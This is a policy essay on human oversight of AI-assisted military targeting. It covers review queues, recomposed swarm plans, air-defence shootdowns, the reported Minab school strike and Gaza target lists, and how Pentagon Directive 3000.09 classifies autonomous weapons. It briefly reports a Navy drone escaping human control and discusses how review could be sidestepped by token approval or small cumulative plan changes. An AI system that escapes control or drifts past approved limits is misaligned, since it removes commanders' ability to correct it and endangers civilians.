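Taking back control from a machine also takes time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. An officer supervising a swarm has more to work out than a driver with one car and a view of the road, because she has to find out which of many vehicles has the problem and what it was doing. Crews of automated air defences have had to make a similar switch from watching to deciding, sometimes with fatal results.

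The same officer can face both problems within minutes. Suppose she is supervising 20 boats on a quiet patrol when jamming knocks out their satellite navigation. All 20 request help at once, and if each needs 30 seconds, the last one waits nine and a half minutes. Fan-out doesn't capture this delay because it averages over requests that arrive at separate times. Software could put the most dangerous boats at the front of the queue and order the rest to stop, but stopping within range of enemy missiles is also dangerous.

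### Killing, enemies and long operations

The studies leave out much of what would make the job hard in war. Cummings and Mitchell's participants could veto a simulated shot, but the study measured delays, not whether they vetoed the right shots. In OFFSET, printed tags stood for hostile fighters, civilians and bombs, so a robot could identify each one by reading its tag correctly. Adams and colleagues expect that real recognition software, with its errors and uncertain identifications, could add to the commander's workload.

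They had also tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. A commander approving a strike would therefore have to rely on the software's label for the target or spend time getting a better look. Under the fan-out formula, the longer she takes over each decision, the fewer groups she can handle. If each attack group needs a decision every 20 minutes and she takes two minutes over it, she can handle 11 groups at most. If she takes ten minutes, because there may be civilians in the building, she can handle three.

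Nobody in these experiments deliberately tried to overload the operator. OFFSET's organizers moved the hazards around between shifts, but the hazards were printed tags that couldn't react to how busy the commander was. An enemy could send cheap decoys towards several groups at once, each requiring a human decision, and make the real attack while the commander was dealing with them.

The studies also covered short periods. Hunt's clips lasted seconds, and Cummings and Mitchell's missions lasted half an hour. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, in an exercise where the team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site. Commander 2 reported being physically tired towards the end of the longest shifts, and thought sitting down would have solved the problem. He had a colleague to take the next shift, but CSBA's lieutenant, cut off from headquarters with his boats, might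 have no one to relieve him.

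## How much time human judgment has at machine speed

In CSBA's design, no unit acts on a plan until a person has approved it. Software can produce plans in seconds, but an officer needs minutes to review each one. If plans arrive faster than officers can read them, the force must either act more slowly or review less.

### Reviews in a queue

Suppose an officer needs three minutes to review a proposed attack, so she can clear 20 an hour. Proposals won't arrive at neat three-minute intervals, and while she reads one, others wait. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that proposals arrive at random moments and that reviews vary in length around their average. In that model, the average time from a proposal's arrival to her decision, in hours, is:

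1 ÷ (reviews she can do in an hour − proposals that arrive in an hour)

If 18 proposals arrive an hour and a commander can review 20, each proposal takes on average 1 ÷ (20 − 18) hours, or 30 minutes, from arrival to decision. That includes 27 minutes of waiting and three minutes of review.

| Proposals an hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
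| 14 | 70% | 10 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 30 | All of it | Grows without end |

If every review took exactly three minutes, the average time at 18 an hour would fall to 16.5 minutes. Delays in real fighting would probably be longer than in the model because attacks come in bursts.

If an officer takes three minutes to review each proposal and 30 arrive every hour, her backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches 60 after six hours. To keep up, she would have to cut her reviews to less than two minutes, because at exactly two minutes she would have no slack to clear a backlog. A second officer would bring the average time from proposal to decision down to about seven minutes without shortening any review. But a navy takes years to train an officer, and a control system can easily generate more proposals in the meantime.

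Clark and colleagues acknowledge that units may move, drop out of contact or be destroyed while the commander reviews a plan. In the model with 18 proposals an hour, about 72 percent take longer than ten minutes to get a decision, and a boat travelling at 20 knots covers more than three nautical miles in that time. The software could keep updating the plan while she reads, but she might approve a different plan from the one she read.

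CSBA's design principles include "Tempo and parallelism over Optimality". A good plan now can indeed be better than an excellent one in an hour. But Clark and colleagues would judge a force mainly by how many separate dilemmas it gives the enemy and how quickly. An officer who spends two extra minutes checking a target lowers her force's score on both measures, and finding a mistake does not raise it.

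### What an approval covers after recomposition

Recomposition can also change a plan after an officer has approved it. Suppose the officer in the harbour example approved the plan in which two missile boats attack the battery from the sea. One boat sinks on the way, and the software replaces it with an armed drone that has a larger warhead and flies in over a village. The task, target and deadline are the same, but she chose the plan partly because its route put nobody in danger, and any estimate of civilian harm was for a different weapon coming from a different direction.

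A commander's approval could cover the task, so that any units may carry it out in any arrangement. The software can then recompose the force as quickly as it is able, but her review of the original plan has very little effect on how the task is carried out. Or her approval could cover only the exact plan, so that every change comes back to her for review. If a typical plan changes three times, it needs four reviews, and the most she can handle drops from 20 plans an hour to five.

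A compromise is to record the features that mattered to her decision, such as who is at risk, what the weapon can damage, the route and the timing. The software could swap units as long as these features stayed within limits she set. If only one change in ten went outside those limits, each plan would need 1.3 reviews on average and she could handle about 15 plans an hour.

The software would have to compare each new version with the plan she approved, not the previous one. Otherwise small changes could add up. If the software may move an aim point by up to 50 metres without asking, five 40-metre moves in the same direction would shift it 200 metres without her approval.

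### Air defence crews with minutes to decide

Crews of automated air defences have worked under this kind of time pressure for decades. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

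His crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport. Crew members, frightened and in a hurry, also misread the data from the ship's Aegis combat system and reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, when the system had correctly recorded it climbing. The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

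The Army's Patriot system, which can shoot down aircraft as well as missiles, failed differently in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its operators can be in the loop, where they must approve each shot, or on the loop, where they watch and can stop the system from firing. On 23 March a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal wasn't working, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. CSBA's lieutenant, cut off by jamming, would be in a similar position.

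On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, and there were 4,000 friendly flights for each real missile, about two alarms in seven would be false. A crew with a minute to decide would have little chance of telling which alarms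 were real.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Air defence crews face short deadlines because an enemy missile may be on its way. In the opening attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, the United States chose when to strike.

Officials have said little about how long anyone reviewed each target. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said in a video that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He also said that people keep final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The Pentagon reported 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

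*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven, running Anthropic's language model Claude, generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. The Post's figure is for targets proposed, not targets hit, and nobody has published how many of the software's proposals people rejected. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven for a claim that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

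A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. Reviewing each for three minutes would take 50 hours of work, which would require three people on duty at all times. Reviewing each for an hour would require 42 people on duty at all times, which is still possible for a large headquarters. The total therefore doesn't show that review was impossible or that anyone did it well, and none of these reports gives a review time per target.

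On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts are higher. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to reporters. According to the Los Angeles Times, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. US military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

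An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. US doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Centcom used it.

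The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalize targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

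The reporting doesn't establish that software chose the school on its own, or how long anyone looked at the site before approving the strike. Former officials quoted by Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, blamed people, not AI. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but their report isn't binding, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to hold back a Pentagon report on the strike until after the elections, while draft bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

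The error in the database was years old when the war began, but the speed of the fighting may have removed the chance to catch it. Spending half an hour on recent images of each of the 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or a little over three working days for 20 analysts. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. Still, the pitch and the walls were visible from space, and nothing about the building required a decision within minutes.

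After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that checks the intelligence again for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Its value will depend on its sources, because a program that rereads the same database would again identify the target as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some targeting experts suggest an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would at least add separate information.

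### Reports from Gaza

The most specific claims about review times come from Israel's war in Gaza, and the Israeli military disputes them. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

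The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must examine every target independently. A different system, known as the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that it produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found 50 in a year.

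If the officers' account is right, the 20-second review was nearly useless against the errors that mattered, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass a check that he was a man. A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name takes about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working eight-hour days could have spent an hour on each name and finished in about 46 days, and the war lasted far longer. The length of the list therefore didn't require such short reviews, though the software made them tempting.

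### Speed and orientation

Much military enthusiasm for fast decisions goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, who described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. Clark and colleagues, who build on this loop, expect cheap sensors to let both sides see almost everything, so they want to confuse the enemy's orientation and speed up US decisions. The gains they list for the US are in deciding and acting.

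Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular version of Boyd's loop reduces it to speed and neglects orientation, which Boyd considered the most important part. Orientation is how people make sense of new information, using their culture, experience and analysis of the situation. It shapes what they notice and how they decide, and without it observations mean little. Software that finds patterns can speed up standard jobs, but its predictions get worse where data is scarce or has been manipulated by an enemy. Johnson therefore expects human judgment to matter more as AI spreads. He doubts that limiting AI to small tactical decisions would contain its effects, since a minor strike can have strategic consequences.

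Minab fits this argument well. Everyone who relied on the database was wrong about what the building was, and deciding faster only meant acting on that mistake sooner. Johnson's broader claim, that AI can't reliably help people understand a strategic situation, rests on theory, not experiments. People also misread situations without AI. The Vincennes crew expected an attack and heard a climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter.

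CSBA expects its software to free commanders' time for this kind of thinking, but a headquarters has to reserve the saved time for it. According to the officials, Centcom saved hours of staff work, but the compressed schedule still left too little time to check the targets.

### Whether review is worth the delay

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review limits how fast a force can act. AI can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but as long as a person decides, the decision cycle runs at human speed. An enemy who lets machines decide would be orders of magnitude faster. The article limits this argument to certain decisions and considers it strongest for cyber defence. It cites a tracker in which the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack on it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

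Even with only a day available, though, waiting half an hour for a person to approve a repair uses about 2 percent of that time. The delay becomes decisive when attacks follow within minutes, which the tracker projects for 2028. Incoming missiles already leave only minutes to respond. A raid on a fixed building usually allows longer, so a commander shouldn't accept lack of time as a reason to skip human judgment there, even though it is a valid reason in missile defense.

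The Cipher Brief also asks what a human reviewer does. A reviewer who redoes the machine's work cancels most of the savings, but one who doesn't adds little. Some reviews, however, are much quicker than the original work. For example, a reviewer can compare a target's label with a recent photograph without planning the strike again. A headquarters could also check a sample thoroughly. With 50 hours for 1,000 proposals, it could spend three minutes on each or an hour on each of 50. If 5 percent of the proposals are bad and an hour's check always finds the problem, a random sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one bad one. Finding one would be a good reason to stop and examine the list, but sampling doesn't protect people near the other 950 targets if the strikes go ahead.

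Approval without enough time was a main subject of *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held on 16 September. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control. One witness, Mysyshyn, spoke of an "approval button", a phrase that fits a reviewer who has time only to agree. Two others, Klasing and Chapa, discussed the time and information reviewers need and the importance of audits. Audits need records, which may not exist. Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) reports that when asked about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used.

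A force can also slow down on purpose. The United States wanted to paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, and every hour of delay would have given missile crews time to launch. That is a strong reason to hit launchers quickly but a weaker reason to hit a naval compound on the first day, although its boats and staff could have scattered. Planners could sort targets by how much a delay would matter, strike the urgent ones first, and spend the next day checking the rest. This would count as worse performance on CSBA's two measures.

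### Making the decision beforehand

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign it and to agree now on which judgments should stay with people. His closest comparison is automated air defences, which fire without a person's intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. A commander could set similar limits for a mosaic force on the area, the period, the types of target and the conditions under which an attack must stop, and she could do so hours earlier, with time to think.

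Her judgment then depends on facts that may change, and on whether a machine can recognize the change.

| Decision | Can a commander make it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Where and when units may attack | Yes, if she knows who else uses the area |
| Which types of target they may attack | Partly, because the software has to recognize them |
| Whether one uncrewed unit may replace another | Yes, within limits on route and weapon |
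| Whether a building is still military | Yes, if the check is recent and has an expiry date |
| How many civilians are near a moving target | No, though she can set a maximum |
| Whether enemy soldiers are surrendering | No |
| Whether a lawful strike is still worth its political cost | Only for changes she has foreseen |

The Tornado case shows the weakness of limiting target types. A rule to fire only at missiles is sensible, but it didn't protect the aircraft because the software mistook it for a missile. The Vincennes case shows how an area limit could help, since the airliner was on a recognized civilian air route. Requiring extra confirmation before firing at anything on that route would have taken time, though, and if the plane had been an F-14 about to attack, the crew could have lost the ship.

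Time limits matter because approvals become outdated at different rates. If there is a 1 percent chance in any ten minutes that civilians will move into an area, the chance that they have done so is about 6 percent after an hour and 17 percent after three. An approval for an area like that might last 20 minutes, while one for a warship far out at sea could last all night. At Minab the facts had changed over years, so even a very loose rule, such as one barring strikes on buildings whose use nobody had confirmed in the past year, would have sent the target back for checking without requiring anyone to decide quickly.

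Political judgments are the hardest to put into limits. Summers explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose help is needed for a later settlement. The commander can forbid attacks near an embassy, but she can't write a rule for a ceasefire proposal that arrives while her drones are in the air.

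She therefore needs a quick way to stop units that are already moving. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes, long enough to capsize a tugboat. The harbour officer also has to decide what her boats should do if they lose contact with her. If they always stop, the enemy can protect the battery by jamming her radio. If they always carry on, she can't call them off when the evacuation ships are delayed or a bus full of evacuees stops beside the quarry. She could choose a different rule for each task, letting the boats continue an attack from the sea until 4 a.m. without hearing from her, but forbidding any drone to fire near the village unless she can still reach it.

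## How the split fits the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

An officer who lets armed boats attack without further orders from her must also comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department reissued it in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). An official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change" (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

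### What the directive requires

The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

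The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who reads this as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, without manual control of the weapon itself. A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. This is closer to the "meaningful human command" of Hepworth and colleagues than to constant supervision, and it allows an officer to set limits hours before an attack.

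Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The directive's glossary lists jamming, decoys and human error among the causes of failure. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, since the risk could be removed entirely only by never attacking.

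Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. If the algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

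Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed platforms from urgent or massed attacks, or that protect uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire only at equipment. Patriot in its automatic mode would probably qualify, despite the friendly aircraft it shot down in 2003. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

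### How the directive classifies weapons

The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used "human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system finds and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

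Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and guide the missile in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets are selected.

Target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific target group for engagement. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a specific target group.

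People often translate these terms as "in the loop" and "on the loop", which can mislead. A department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe what US forces do, but the directive doesn't require it. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that attack with no operator involved after activation, and officials can approve them through the senior review. Just Security reads the policy as not currently authorizing any offensive weapon of this kind and notes that nobody has reported one in US service, but the directive doesn't forbid one that passes review.

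The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

### A rule about weapons and a plan for forces

The directive concerns whether a weapon selects and engages targets, while CSBA's division of labor concerns software that chooses units and gives them tasks. An arrangement can therefore satisfy one and violate the other.

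Suppose a commander orders a force to sink any enemy missile boat in a strait before dawn. She approves a plan, and her boats then find and attack their targets by themselves. This is within CSBA's limit on machine control because a person set the task and approved the plan. Under the directive, though, the boats are autonomous weapons and would normally need senior review.

If a program decides which waters to search and sends out unarmed drones on its own, it has written its own orders and approved its own plan, which CSBA rules out. But the Pentagon's directive doesn't apply, because the drones carry no weapons.

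It is harder to say whether the control system counts as a weapon system. The directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long included the related equipment, services and people that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A missile boat that can't get a target without the control system arguably needs that software as much as its radar. A planning tool that gives a staff a list of targets seems more like office software than part of a weapon, even if the staff accepts nearly everything on the list.

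If the control system is part of a weapon system, the Pentagon must test it against an enemy who tries to fool it, and its display must meet the directive's standards. Otherwise, those duties apply only to the missile. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI still apply, and they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they don't require a review by three senior officials.

### Five cases

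The harbour officer sees a missile launcher in a drone's picture and orders an attack. The control software assigns the attack to a missile boat, which fires only at that launcher. Under the directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon system because a person selected the target. The directive's list of things software may do doesn't include choosing the weapon, but the list isn't exhaustive.

The directive defines an operator as someone who "operates a platform or weapon system", which fits the officer awkwardly because she didn't know which boat would fire. Elsewhere it mentions commanders and operators separately. The sensible reading is that she operates the boat through the control system, but the drafters seem to have had in mind a person who already has a particular weapon.

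**A person approves a course of action that lists targets.** If the commander named every target in her task orders, this is the same as the first case. If she ordered the software to make the harbour mouth safe, and it returned a plan to attack a launcher, a radar and three patrol boats, the software identified the targets and she accepted them. The system is still semi-autonomous if accepting a plan counts as selecting the targets in it.

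The directive partly supports that reading, because it lets software identify possible targets and show them to an operator. But the operator must keep control over the decision to select "individual targets and specific target groups". Under the wargames' rule against editing plans, an officer could only accept or reject a plan with 40 targets as a whole. She would control the plan, but it is doubtful that she would control the choice of each target. The directive also sets no minimum time for a selection, so one made with a single click could satisfy the definition as well as one made after an hour's study. Only the general requirement for appropriate judgment limits this, and the directive does not define it.

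If an officer approves an attack on six launcher trucks that a drone is watching in a quarry, the weapons are semi-autonomous under the directive, because she has approved a specific target group. The weapons are autonomous if she instead approves an attack on all launcher trucks, because that is a type of target.

The directive is harder to apply when the target group breaks up. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks. A tank moving at 20 miles an hour could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square miles, and other tanks may be in the same area. If the drones have tracked each tank continuously, they are still attacking targets the operator selected. If they have to find tanks again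 and guess which ones belonged to the group, they are choosing targets by type, and the better reading is that they have become autonomous.

**A person sets an area, a time and a target type, and the force recomposes itself.** For example, an officer allows attacks on any missile launcher on a headland until 4 a.m. The software decides which units search and which fire, and changes these assignments as the force loses boats. Under the directive, this is an autonomous weapon system, and it is also operator-supervised if she can watch each attack and stop it in time. It would normally need senior review because she is using it to attack, not to defend.

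The directive's exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles might seem to cover an uncrewed boat that fires at a launcher because the launcher threatens it. A mosaic force consists largely of uncrewed vehicles, so under a generous reading of the exemption, much of an offensive could count as self-defence.

It is also unclear what the officials would review. Each missile might be unable to choose a target while the force as a whole chooses many, so the review has to cover the network. But the network keeps changing. A force with ten types of unit can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more types, and testing each one for a week would take more than 19 years. Officials would have to approve a range of combinations from a sample of tests, then decide how far the force could be recomposed before it differed "substantially" from what they had approved. The directive uses that word but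 provides no way to measure the difference.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones that the control system sends to photograph the headland, as long as a person chooses the target from the pictures. But if a drone's software labels a truck as a launcher and sends its position straight to an armed boat, which fires without human approval, the drone has selected the target. The drone, the boat and the link between them then look like one autonomous weapon system, even though the drone alone is exempt.

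| Case | Classification under the 2023 text | Senior review? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software picks the shooter for a person's target | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether someone who hasn't chosen a weapon is its operator |
| Person approves a plan that lists targets | Semi-autonomous, if approval is selection | No | Whether accepting a whole plan selects each target |
| Person approves a target group | Semi-autonomous if the group is particular | No | What happens when the group scatters |
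| Person sets area, time and type, and the force recomposes | Autonomous, perhaps operator-supervised | Yes, for attacks | What counts as the system, and as defence |
| Software tasks only unarmed sensors | Outside the directive | No | Whether the sensors feed a weapon directly |

In three of these cases, the weapon needs no senior review because a person has selected the target, even though software may have done most of the analysis behind that choice. A developer could avoid the review by keeping a person at the end of the process to press a button. The review would be most likely to apply to a force that attacks by itself, the arrangement officers would be least likely to mistake for human choice.

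These classifications depend on a weapon's intended use as well as its engineering. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, though an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, but defines a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do. A drone with no approved autonomous mode could fit either definition, and the only difference between the two might be a software update.

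### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

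The memorandum gives few instructions for the directive itself. The new version must respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals, so a control system could not be part of it. But the memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment" or specify whether the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons should change.

No reissued directive could be found by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. If it did, Congress should know, because a fiscal 2024 law requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Later laws added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a written notice whenever the department waives the review. Unless an unpublished version has replaced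 it, the 2023 text and its definitions still apply.

### The case for faster fielding

In a January 2026 memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", Basumallik and colleagues report. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and said that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he says a lesson from Ukraine is that a military needs a system built to adapt and shouldn't rely on one type of drone.

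The command is not due until October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the office preparing for it, which is already working on a buying process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders issued further deadlines by 2 December.

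The argument for speed is good when the enemy adapts quickly. If an enemy needs eight months to counter a new drone, and approval takes six, the troops get two useful months. Hegseth applied this reasoning in his memo on defences against drones, signed on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and gave lawyers ten days to review a weapon once they have the information they need. He left the rules on operating these defences unchanged. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November.

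Some measures in that memo save time without lowering any standard. For example, one service must accept another's test results for the same equipment and may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Other measures, such as interim approvals before the paperwork is complete, save time by giving up some assurance. An update to Directive 3000.09 could do either, so calling it "faster" doesn't show whether it would reduce assurance.

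The argument is also weaker for planning software than for drones. A flaw in the control system would affect every cell, and the people using it might not notice for months. Delay would also have a drawback here, since staffs would have to keep planning by hand, but they would not be under drone attack during testing.

### Gallego's letter

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces after an accident. An enemy would then have a reason to cause one by tricking a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

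Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They cover assessments of enemy manipulation, the protection of civilians in host countries, and whether the United States briefs its allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Two mention AI systems that support decisions, including those that recommend targets. NOTUS reported later in June that he had not received a reply.

His letter treats recommendations and weapons as one safety problem, although the directive covers mainly the weapons. If the control system mistakes an allied boat for an enemy one and an officer approves the attack, using a semi-autonomous missile does not make the allied crew any safer.

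Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that his team had written the text to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. He would still like Congress to write into law the central role of people in decisions to use force.

### Repairing the definitions

Just Security argues for keeping the directive's structure and updating its terms. It says the department should explain how tightly bounded a specific target group has to be, with guidance for cases like the scattered tanks. It also says the department should clarify where "agentic" planning software fits. Such software plans and carries out several steps by itself, and Scale AI has described it as a teammate that proposes courses of action. The article says individual weapons may become parts of a larger mesh of connected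 machines, which closely resembles mosaic warfare. This would strain any policy written around the single weapon system.

The proposal for target groups is a modest update. A rule could require sensors to track each member of the group continuously, or require the operator to confirm the target again after a set time. The second change, covering planning programs, is bigger than the article's title suggests. Much of the directive concerns engagements, such as when a weapon must stop attacking or request more input, but planning programs don't engage targets. New rules would have to cover how a program builds its list of options, which ones it drops, and how old its data may be.

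### What Congress may require

Both houses included AI provisions in their drafts of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The House committee's draft addresses the mismatch most directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and set guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The draft lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (choosing a weapon for a target) and recommendations to attack.

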